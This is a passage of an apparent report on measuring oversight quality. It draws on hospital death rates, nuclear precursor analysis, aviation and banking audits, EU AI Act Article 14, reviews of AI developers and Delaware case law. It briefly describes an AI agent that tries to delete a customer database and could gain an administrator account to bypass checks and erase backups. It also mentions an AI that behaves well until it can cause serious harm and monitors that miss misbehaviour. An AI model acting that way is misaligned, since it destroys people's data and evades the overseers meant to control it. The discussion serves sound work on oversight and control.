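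### How closely process scores track deaths

In the subtitle of *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, Lilford and Pronovost (2010) call the practice "a bad idea that just won't go away". One difficulty is that even large differences in care may barely affect the death rate. *Assessing the quality of care* describes two fictional hospitals that differed greatly in how often they gave heart attack patients treatments known to work. Detecting the resulting difference in deaths would have taken several years of data. By contrast, if managers see that only 30% of eligible patients receive clot-dissolving drugs within six hours, they know immediately that care needs to improve and what to change.

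Werner and Bradlow (2006), in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*, tested whether American hospitals' performance scores were related to their death rates. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, publishes the scores on a website for patients. Hospitals with better scores had lower death rates after adjustment for risk, but the differences were small.

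Other research is slightly more encouraging. The Commonwealth Fund's *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (2007) summarises a study by Ashish Jha and colleagues in which high process scores went with 7 to 15% lower odds of death for each of three conditions. If 10% of patients would otherwise die, this means a death rate of 8.6 to 9.4%. That would save many lives across a country, but a statistician comparing two hospitals would need about 7,000 patients with the condition at each to have an 80% chance of detecting even the difference between 10% and 8.6% (own arithmetic).

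If process scores are only weakly linked to deaths, either one could be the poorer measure of care. The scores may leave out most of what good hospitals do, or deaths may depend mostly on things hospitals cannot change. A strong link would also be ambiguous. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) point out that the scored treatments may save lives directly, or may just be more common at hospitals that are good in other ways. To separate these explanations, they compared differences in mortality across 3,657 hospitals with the differences that clinical trials of the same treatments would predict. If deaths differ more than the trials predict, something else about the high-scoring hospitals is probably saving lives too.

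A benefits agency would face the same question if it found that clerks who open more documents make fewer errors. Requiring every clerk to open more documents would reduce errors only if opening them prevents mistakes.

### Counting near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear accidents are so rare that a ratio of observed to expected harms is not much use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also analyses events in which a plant came closer than usual to damaging its reactor core. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the agency set up its accident sequence precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

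For an event such as a power cut, the NRC calculates the probability that it would lead to core damage, given whatever else had failed. If a plant ran for a time with broken equipment but nothing else went wrong, the NRC calculates how much the broken equipment raised the probability of core damage over that period. In general, a case counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million.

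To calculate the probability, an analyst starts with a computer model of the plant, which lists the combinations of failures that would lead to core damage and how likely each failure is. The analyst changes the model so that anything that failed during the event is treated as certain to fail. Equipment that worked usually keeps its normal probability of failure, because it might not have worked. The model then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to core damage.

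### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a storm with winds of over 100 miles per hour damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators supplied its safety systems for about 25 hours. Debris also clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one of the generators, so operators bypassed it. The core was not damaged. *Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter, 2021) shows how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission represented these events in its model.

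| What happened | What the analysis assumed |
|---|---|
| The plant lost outside power | Certain to happen |
| Outside power remained unavailable for about 23 hours | No recovery within 12 hours, and a 0.2% chance that operators would fail to restore it within 24 |
| One of two strainers clogged, and operators bypassed it | Certain to clog, with a 0.1% chance that operators would fail to bypass it |
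| A diesel fire pump was out for maintenance | Out of service, but operators could restore it |
| Both diesel generators worked | Each could have failed, with its normal probability |

The average estimate of the probability of core damage was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. That average was more than 400 times the threshold for counting such an event at this plant as a precursor. In the most likely route to core damage, which accounted for about 35% of the risk, both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems fail and power is not restored within 30 minutes.

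The plant also had portable generators and pumps that operators could have used if the permanent ones failed. Without them, the estimate would have been 7.8 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 130. Hunter also calculated the probability under other assumptions. It would have been 1.5 × 10⁻³ if bypassing the strainer had doubled the chance that its generator would fail while running, and 1.9 × 10⁻³ if operators had been five times as likely to make mistakes with the portable equipment. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but under all these assumptions the plant came much closer to disaster than the harmless result suggests.

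### A dangerous event without a bad overseer

None of this means anyone at Duane Arnold did a bad job. Inspectors concluded that operators had followed appropriate procedures, and found no violations of more than minor significance. Much of the risk came from the storm and the plant's design. The plant had only two safety-related diesel generators and no second reactor next door to supply power.

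A case from 2024 had the opposite pattern. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes a control room operator at the Watts Bar plant who mistakenly closed a valve, disabling one of two heat-removal systems while the other was out of service for planned maintenance. Inspectors blamed a failure to follow procedures, but the operator reopened the valve after four minutes, so the risk was too low for the event to count as a precursor.

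Precursor analysis therefore corrects for whether the remaining safeguards happened to hold, but not for other outside factors, such as whether a storm hit the plant or how long a mistake went unnoticed. The NRC deliberately counts every failure during an event, regardless of how well the plant's staff performed. Inspectors judge the staff's conduct separately, and their findings accounted for eight of the ten precursors in the 2024 report.

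The programme does produce much more evidence than a count of accidents. In 2024, the NRC screened 165 event reports from plants, examined 24 more closely and classed nine as precursors. It added a tenth from an inspection, which no plant had reported. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, but two of them, including Duane Arnold, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The estimate of that total therefore still depends mostly on two unusual events.

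Hunter reports no increasing trends in the decade's precursors, and takes this as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. I don't think the counts justify that much confidence. By my calculation, an increase of almost half, from 30 precursors in the first five years to 44 in the next five, would not have been statistically significant. Hunter also notes that 16 precursors in the latest three years involved diesel generator failures, matching the highest number in the programme's history, even though the ten-year trend was not significant. A steady count could also reflect milder weather or newer equipment. The National Academy of Engineering describes the programme's main purpose as estimating risk across all plants, so it was not designed to rank the people who run them.

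### Missing counts in AI incident data

Applying either method to AI requires information that public incident databases mostly lack. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, identify three influences on the number of incidents in such a database, which one can write as

*reported incidents = incidents per unit of use × amount of use × share of incidents reported*

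If the number of reports doubles, the system may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested. The total alone does not show which of these happened.

Self-driving cars are an exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it keeps records of the miles they drive, so an evaluator can calculate collisions per mile. Abraham and colleagues had no comparable records for deepfakes, the realistic fake images, audio and video that fraudsters use. They instead counted the stars that users had given eight open-source projects on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. But a star does not show whether anyone used the program or whether they used it for fraud.

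Abraham and colleagues conclude that current reporting cannot establish exactly how likely AI harms are. They suggest that experts use the imperfect data to place each kind of incident in one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion and unmitigated" or "endemic and mitigated". This could help a government decide where to act, but the phases are too broad to show whether one company's overseers are better than another's.

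The incident counts are also unreliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database, compiled largely from news reports, with a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD monitor groups news articles automatically within four-day windows, so an incident that journalists return to months later can appear several times. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent company. But OpenAI's products have many users and attract a lot of press attention, so its high incident count is poor evidence about the quality of its oversight.

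The table lists the counts an evaluator would need in order to separate an overseer's work from outside factors.

| Count | What it is for | Where an evaluator might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks or hours of use | Turning harms into a rate | Company records; California's mileage records for self-driving cars |
| Dangerous actions that the system attempted | Estimating how often hazards arise | Company logs |
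| Attempts that the overseer stopped | Estimating the detection rate | Company logs |
| Attempts that the overseer missed but something else stopped | Finding misses that did no damage | Company logs; occasionally incident databases |
| Harms | Calculating observed over expected harms | Incident databases, if someone reported them |

The AI Incident Database counts near misses, since it defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event". But journalists seldom hear about an error that a colleague quietly corrected. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that public databases lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools. Developers can collect all of this, but outsiders cannot analyse it if it stays inside the company.

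Some developers publish part of what is needed. For example, OpenAI reported the number of tasks and the number of serious flags from its simulated replay of coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and Sol, but not the misbehaviour its monitor missed.

Srivastava and Sah suggest showing how much unreported incidents could change a comparison. Suppose developer A reports 30 incidents and developer B reports 10, in ten million tasks each. If A reports all of its incidents and B reports between a fifth and all of its own, B's true number is between 10 and 50, so nobody can tell which developer had fewer. A regulator that punished A for its higher count would encourage both companies to report less. They mention aviation's confidential reporting system as a mature way to collect near misses. For AI, they consider the most direct source to be audit data from the companies that use the systems.

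Comparing developers would help most with shocks that affect all of them. If someone publishes a new way to trick chatbots into giving dangerous instructions, attempts will probably rise at every company that week. A company whose safeguards fail more often than its competitors' under the same attack should explain why. But companies also have different customers and products, and there are only a few large ones, so outside factors specific to each company would not average out as well as they might among hundreds of benefits offices.

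### Precursor analysis for an AI agent

An evaluator could adapt the NRC's method to judge an overseer more directly. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a customer database, the human reviewer approves the action without reading it, and a permission check blocks the deletion. Earlier tests suggest that the check fails 5% of the time and that restoring the data from backups fails 2% of the time. After the reviewer approved the deletion, the chance of permanent loss was 5% × 2%, or 0.1%.

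The evaluator can then repeat the calculation for a competent reviewer, who might miss 10% of such attempts, which would have made the chance of permanent loss 0.01%. The difference of 0.09 percentage points is the risk that the actual reviewer's miss added, compared with competent review of the same attempt. It would be the same whether or not the data survived. A company could add up these differences over many attempts, as long as it also included the attempts that the reviewer stopped. Otherwise even a competent reviewer's occasional misses would add up to a bad score.

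The weak point is that safeguards often fail together. In the Duane Arnold analysis, the NRC assumed that about 13% of clogging events would block both strainers, because the same debris could reach both. In the invented example, the agent might have obtained an administrator account that could bypass the permission check and erase the backups. If every failure of the check happened that way, the chance of permanent loss after the reviewer's miss would be 5%, or 50 times the original estimate.

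Nuclear analysts have detailed models of each plant and decades of data on pumps, valves and generators. AI developers replace their models within months, which leaves them little time to collect comparable data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. It cites work by Simon Mylius that uses language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports and arranges them in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine. Such a tree could help show which safeguards were involved, but someone would still have to measure how often each one fails.

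### Rare catastrophes

For the worst harms, correcting the outcome record barely helps because the record contains so few events. Suppose a risk model predicts 0.01 catastrophes over some period for a developer with average oversight. If none happens, the ratio of observed to expected catastrophes is 0, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 370. The record is consistent with perfect oversight and with oversight hundreds of times worse than average.

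If one catastrophe happens, the ratio is 100 and the interval runs from about 2.5 to 560 (own arithmetic). The developer's oversight may have been worse than average, but the model that produced the figure of 0.01 may also have been wrong, since nobody had been able to check it against previous catastrophes. Combining the records of ten similar developers would raise the expected number only to 0.1.

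Near misses can fill part of this gap if a catastrophe would usually result from several smaller failures, because some of those failures should then occur without the others. But an AI system that behaved well until it could cause serious harm might produce no near misses. With such a system, a low count would be no reason for confidence, however carefully the company kept its logs.

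## Audits and compliance ratings

An auditor can assess an oversight arrangement before anything has gone wrong by checking it against a written list of requirements. The arrangement's compliance rating is a score for how much of the list it meets. A high rating is good evidence of quality only if arrangements that score well also prevent more harm. AI oversight is too new for much evidence on this, but international bodies have rated national aviation and banking regulators since 1999, and researchers have compared those ratings with air crashes and the financial health of banks.

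### How ICAO scores aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, audits the national authorities that oversee airlines, airports and air traffic control. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* divides a national oversight system into eight "critical elements". Five cover setting up the system, from passing an aviation law to training inspectors. The other three cover running it, which means licensing people and companies, checking on them afterwards, and resolving safety problems.

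Auditors work through a list of "protocol questions", of which there were 790 in the edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. They mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. Questions about aircraft manufacturing, for example, do not apply to a country that makes no aircraft. If a country cannot produce enough evidence that it complies, the answer is not satisfactory. The score is

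*effective implementation = satisfactory questions / applicable questions × 100*

A country with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory answers scores 70%, slightly above the global average of 68.67% at the end of 2024.

Every question has the same weight, so two countries could both score 80%, one because some of its manuals are out of date and the other because its inspectors let known faults go unrepaired. ICAO reduces this problem by calculating separate scores for priority questions, which have a significant effect on operational safety, and for the three elements that concern using the system. The table shows the average score for each element across 159 countries. The last column was calculated for this report.

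| Element | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Authority with staff and funding | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

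Scores for the five elements that concern setting up a system rose by an average of 9.6 points, and scores for the three that concern using it rose by 3.7. In Western and Central Africa, the 2024 average was 83% for aviation law but only 36% for resolving safety issues. Countries seem to find it easier to create an oversight system than to make it work. Part of the difference may arise because ICAO can accept some corrections without visiting the country, mainly those to laws, regulations, policies and written procedures.

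Scores can also change a lot between audits. Among countries audited more than once in the decade, ICAO counted 50 cases where the score rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 where it fell, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the average gain of about five points as a sign that the programme improves oversight. Some of these changes are probably real, since a small authority can lose half its inspectors in a year. But such large changes in both directions also suggest that a single score is a rough measure.

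### Do countries with high scores have fewer crashes?

ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) states that the scores correlate with accident rates. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) describes an earlier ICAO analysis that found higher accident rates in regions with weak licensing, surveillance and resolution of safety problems. At the time, 68% of the countries ICAO had audited had no formal programme for checking that airlines followed the rules.

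Independent research supports this. Spence (2013), in the master's thesis *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, and that the relationship was statistically significant regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. They again found a relationship between compliance and fatalities, and also found that fatality rates were associated with a country's GDP and population.

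Wealth makes these results hard to interpret. A rich country can pay for more inspectors, but also for newer aircraft, better radar and longer runways. In this invented example, a country's accident rate depends only on whether it is rich or poor, and all countries have the same amount of traffic.

| Countries | Number with high scores | Number with low scores | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
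| Rich | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Poor | 6 | 24 | 10 |

The high-scoring countries average 3.6 accidents per million flights and the low-scoring ones 8.4, even though the score has no effect on safety. Comparing rich countries only with other rich countries would reveal this. Researchers sometimes fail to account for outside factors such as wealth. Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, point out that early studies linking crashes to national culture did not control for GDP or severe weather.

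Spence's finding that the relationship holds regardless of wealth is therefore encouraging, but wealth is only one thing that well-run countries have in common. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) found that countries with more effective governments also have higher ICAO scores. Such governments may make flying safer in many ways unrelated to their aviation inspectors. Controlling for the quality of government would remove some of this influence, but it might also remove part of the effect researchers want to measure, because the aviation authority is part of the government.

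Traffic volume is another outside factor. ICAO found that countries with more flights tend to have higher scores, and warned that accident rates are volatile where there are few flights. In 2010 Oceania had five accidents in about a million departures, a rate of 4.8 per million, but the underlying rate could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11. One more accident would have raised Oceania's rate by almost 1.0 and North America's by 0.1 (own arithmetic). At the global rate of about four accidents per million departures, a country with 50,000 departures a year would average one accident every five years, so it would take decades to learn much about its regulator from its accident record.

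Foreign airlines, which other countries' regulators oversee, may also operate many of the flights in a small country. A failing regulator may oversee some careful airlines. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* cautions that a published "significant safety concern" is about the country's oversight and not necessarily about its airlines.

Accident investigation has the lowest average score of any area, at 56%. A country that investigates poorly probably fails to record some minor accidents, so its recorded accident rate could rise as its oversight improves. Deaths are much harder to miss, but their number depends heavily on which aircraft crash. The 707 deaths on scheduled flights in 2010 came from only 19 accidents.

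ICAO also compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to each year's traffic. The audits began in 1999, and the actual number has since fallen far below the projection. ICAO acknowledges that technology and other safety measures contributed. The comparison also depends on the assumption that the accident rate would never have fallen below its previous minimum without the audits. ICAO has now audited 187 of its 193 members, which leaves hardly any unaudited countries for comparison.

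### Bank supervisors and the Basel Core Principles

The Basel Committee, a forum for bank supervisors, published its Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision in 1997. At the time of the studies below there were 25 principles, covering matters such as supervisors' legal powers, the licensing of banks, capital requirements and inspections. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have assessed countries against them since 1999. Experienced supervisors from other countries grade the country on each principle, from compliant to non-compliant. They are supposed to consider practice as well as law, and staff at the two institutions check the grades for consistency.

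Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, tested whether banks are safer in countries with better grades. They used data on over 3,000 banks in 86 countries and measured each bank's safety by its Z-score, which is unrelated to the *z* in the formula for d′. The usual definition is

*Z-score = (return on assets + equity/assets) / standard deviation of return on assets*

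Equity is the part of a bank's assets that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses. If a bank has equity worth 9% of its assets and normally earns a 1% return on those assets, with a standard deviation of 2%, its Z-score is 5. Its return would have to fall five standard deviations below normal to wipe out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank.

Neither the overall compliance index nor any of its components was robustly associated with banks' Z-scores. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache also calculated a Z-score for each country's banking system and again found no relationship.

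The sample included three thousand banks but only 86 countries, and each compliance grade applies to a whole country. With one observation per country, a true correlation would have to be about 0.3 for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Measurement errors make a correlation harder to detect. Suppose the real quality of supervision correlates at 0.5 with the real soundness of banks, the grades correlate at 0.6 with real quality, and Z-scores correlate at 0.6 with real soundness. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between grades and Z-scores would be only 0.18 (own arithmetic). A study of 86 countries would probably miss it, even though supervision mattered a great deal.

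An earlier paper, *Banking on the Principles* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008), had found one exception. It measured soundness by Moody's financial strength ratings for banks, which were higher in countries that complied more fully with the principle on information. That principle requires banks to keep accurate records and publish regular financial statements. The result held when the paper controlled for the general quality of institutions, economic conditions, the government's credit rating and reverse causality. Compliance with the other principles had no robust effect. However, Moody's rates only some banks, and its analysts may give higher ratings where they have more information, even if the banks are no safer.

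Other studies disagree with one another. *Basel Compliance and Financial Stability* (Bitar, Ben Naceur and colleagues, 2017), which focuses on Islamic banks, reports that compliance has a strong positive effect on Z-scores. *Does Basel Compliance Matter for Bank Performance?* (Ayadi, Casu and Quinn, 2015) looked at how efficiently banks operate and, according to Digital Finance Analytics' *Basel Compliance Not Linked To Bank Performance*, found no association with overall compliance. A supervisor might reasonably accept some loss of efficiency in return for safety, so that result is weak evidence of whether supervision works.

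### Why the banking result is hard to interpret

Demirgüç-Kunt offers several explanations in the World Bank's *Reforming Bank Regulations*. Accounting figures and market ratings may be poor measures of soundness. The assessments may be weak or too inconsistent between countries to compare, or the grades may be too coarse. She says the researchers cannot tell which is responsible.

The quality of banks' accounts could hide a real benefit of supervision. Suppose two banks both earn 1% on average, have 8% equity and have true returns that swing by 3%. Both should have a Z-score of 3. But if one has a lax supervisor and spreads its losses over several years, its reported returns might swing by only 1.5%, which gives it a Z-score of 6. The other bank would look half as safe because its supervisor did a good job and made it admit its losses promptly.

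National wealth could also bias the result in either direction. Rich countries can afford skilled supervisors, and their banks benefit from reliable courts and stable economies, which would make compliance look more useful than it is. But if their banks hold less equity because investors trust them, wealth would make compliance look less useful than it is. A government may also strengthen supervision because its banks are in trouble, so that good grades and weak banks appear together.

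*Basel core principles and bank soundness*, the World Bank's version of Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache's study, concludes that the results "cast doubt on the usefulness" of the principles in keeping banks sound. The results give good reason to doubt that the grades measure how well supervisors protect banks. They are weaker evidence against the principles themselves, because imprecise grades and Z-scores could hide a substantial benefit.

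The evidence that compliance goes with better results is stronger in aviation than in banking. This may be because a fatal crash is easier to identify than an unsound bank, or because hundreds of specific questions give a more precise rating than 25 broad ones. National wealth and good government may also account for more of the relationship in aviation than the studies allowed for.

### What Article 14 requires

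Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for overseeing AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include some systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration, so the benefits agency's tool would probably count. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

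The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

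When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must also verify each match separately before the user of the system acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. But if the same blurred photographs misled both people every time, 20% would still get through (own arithmetic).

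The five abilities mostly concern two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, knowledge and the power to act. They describe what an overseer should be able to do, and Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum response time. The word "effectively" implies that oversight has to work, but regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as effective.

These duties were originally due to apply mostly from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. There is therefore no enforcement record yet to show whether organisations that comply have better oversight.

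### Checklists and empirical tests

An organisation that wants to show it complies needs to know how someone will check. Langer and colleagues expect the methods to range from checklists to empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist would break Article 14 into items to tick off. A tester would have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. The first two columns of the table follow Langer and colleagues' examples of checklist items, and the third lists what a tester could measure instead.

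| Requirement | Checklist item | Possible test result |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of over-reliance | Someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency | How often the overseer accepts wrong recommendations |
| Understanding of the system | The overseer has received adequate training | How well the overseer predicts which cases the system will get wrong |
| Power to stop the system | There is a stop button | Whether the overseer halts a simulated fault in time |

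The benefits agency could satisfy the first item with an email. The clerk might read it, agree with it and keep approving everything, because knowing about a bias does not necessarily protect people from it. The word "adequate" also leaves each auditor to decide how much training is enough, so their answers could vary.

Langer and colleagues also see no natural end to a checklist, since someone could always add items on the overseer's skills, the maximum shift length or other details. Even a long checklist would not establish whether the overseer catches errors.

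Empirical tests show this much more directly, but they require expertise in psychology and experimental methods, which a small company is unlikely to have. Results from one workplace may not apply in another. Tests may also need repeating whenever the AI system or the staff change, and nobody has settled how often. Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once, so whether an overseer looks vigilant or negligent could depend on the definition used.

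Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would miss an organisation with perfect paperwork and an inattentive overseer, because the organisation would clearly pass the checklist. A regulator could avoid this by also testing a random sample of the organisations that pass. If the overseer approved everything in 10% of those organisations, testing 30 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one (own arithmetic). The regulator would then know that organisations with inattentive overseers can pass its checklist, without having to test everyone.

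Random tests would also help improve the checklist. If overseers with a certain kind of training caught no more errors than others, the regulator could drop that item or change the training. This would be a better check than the banking studies could provide, because the detection rate on known errors depends much more directly on the overseer's work than a bank's health does on its supervisor's.

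Standards should eventually make the requirements more specific. When Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were working on a framework for trustworthy AI, and an international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was still a committee draft. They warn that without concrete standards, companies cannot be sure whether they comply, while almost any arrangement could count as compliant. An organisation could also choose an arrangement and then justify it to the auditor as the best one possible. This would be harder if the organisation had written down what the arrangement should achieve before using it.

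An auditor also has to decide which overseers to assess. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs in real time, people who look for problems across many cases and have the system retrained or redesigned, and people who enforce regulations and contracts. A hospital could have an excellent compliance officer and a radiologist with no time to check the AI tool's reports. If the auditor interviewed only the compliance officer, the hospital would get a high rating even though patients were still at risk from missed bleeds.

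### What outside reviewers of AI developers can see

Article 14 is about overseeing a particular system in use, while recent promises by American developers concern oversight of the company that builds the models. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI that nobody can enforce in court. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board.

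Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to embed outside evaluators within their companies. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026).

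An auditor and an evaluator embedded in the company could produce quite different evidence. An auditor of internal controls would typically ask whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. For example, the auditor might check that someone reviewed every serious alarm from a monitor within a day. That check would not show how often the monitor missed something. The embedded evaluator could measure the misses, but only with permission to run tests on the model and the monitor, or to read the logs and recheck a sample of cases that raised no alarm.

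The time outside testers are given matters as much as their access. Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, were inconclusive partly because Apollo had so little time. A company that had given an outside group the same access could truthfully report that it had allowed external testing.

Reviewers also need some way to influence the outcome. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes how the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual also had an external advisory group, which had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. An auditor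 who checked only whether Ofqual had consulted outside experts would have found that it had.

For AI developers, the equivalent questions are whether reviewers can choose what to examine, whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval, and whether anyone has to respond to those findings. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some findings private, such as a still-working method of bypassing a safeguard. They could let reviewers publish the conclusion and withhold such details for a fixed period.

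### A published rating of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, rates developers in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on seven companies from public documents and a questionnaire. The evidence covered 33 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. A panel of independent experts then graded each company in every area, and the Institute averaged the grades. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. The Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both failed.

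Experts can consider things that a yes-or-no checklist leaves out, such as whether a safety plan is credible. But they can judge only what they can see, so a company that keeps good practices secret will probably get a worse grade than one that publishes them. The two failing grades may therefore partly reflect different customs about disclosure. Some disclosure is valuable in itself, since outsiders cannot correct a problem they do not know about, but it is different from stopping a dangerous action.

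Checking whether the grades predict harm would also be very difficult. With seven companies, the correlation between grades and any measure of harm would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant (own arithmetic). The index is more useful for finding specific gaps, such as a company that has published no plan for dangerous capabilities, than for concluding that a company with a C+ has better overseers than one with a C.

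### Paper compliance and independent reviewers

The common objection to all these ratings is that organisations learn to produce the documents without doing the work. ICAO's results are consistent with this, since average scores for creating oversight systems rose much faster than scores for using them. However, ICAO could report that difference only because its auditors asked about both. A checklist that covered only laws and manuals would have shown a decade of steady progress.

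The latest edition of ICAO's protocol questions, used for audits starting after 1 July 2025, now includes questions on safety management that auditors answer by looking at how a country performs. Auditors can still answer only "satisfactory" or "not satisfactory". This keeps the scores consistent, but a country that barely passes will look the same as one that does excellent work.

A failed checklist item, such as a missing stop button, is often informative even if a pass is not, and checklists are cheap enough to use everywhere. ICAO also says that standard questions make its audits more transparent and consistent, which matters when 193 governments have to accept the results. These are good reasons to use a checklist as a first step, and to go on to a test only after a pass.

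Independence is harder to secure, because the organisation under review usually controls auditors' access and sometimes pays for the audit. Even ICAO, which countries cannot hire or dismiss, postponed ten of its activities between 2022 and 2024 at the request of the countries concerned. The gap between local and headquarters test results at American airports suggests that a lack of independence can meaningfully affect results.

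An outsider, on the other hand, may understand too little to find anything. An evaluator who has spent a year inside an AI company will know which logs to ask for, but may also have made friends there and come to share the company's view of which risks are tolerable. Replacing evaluators regularly would limit this, but some of what they had learned would be lost. A second group could also recheck a random sample of the evaluators' work, as the airport headquarters team did for the local testers. That group would have less reason to agree with the evaluators if someone other than the company chose and paid it.

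## Investigations of single incidents

After an incident, an investigator can examine how an oversight arrangement worked on one occasion, whereas an audit looks at whether it ought to work. To separate what the overseers did from the result, the investigator reconstructs which warning signs existed, who saw them and when, and what those people could have done about them at the time.

Suppose the benefits agency's tool wrongly refuses a disabled applicant and the clerk approves the refusal. The investigator finds that the tool had failed to read a scanned medical report and that the error message went only to the IT department, which had no power over benefit decisions. The clerk, who at first looks careless, saw nothing unusual on the screen. Retraining the clerk would change little, but sending such messages to the clerk might prevent the next wrong refusal.

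### How Delaware courts judge directors

Since the 1990s, courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, have also had to judge oversight separately from results. Directors have a duty to oversee their company, and shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf for neglecting that duty. These suits usually follow a disaster, so judges have to decide how strongly the disaster suggests that the directors neglected their duty.

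The *Caremark* case (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Judge William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. He reasoned that directors are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as never trying to set up a reasonable system for bringing problems to their attention.

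The state's Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors fail it if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. The bank in that case, AmSouth, had paid $50 million because employees did not report suspicious transactions. But it had staff responsible for such reports, and they regularly briefed the board. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit and warned against using a bad outcome to second-guess directors who had received no warning signs.

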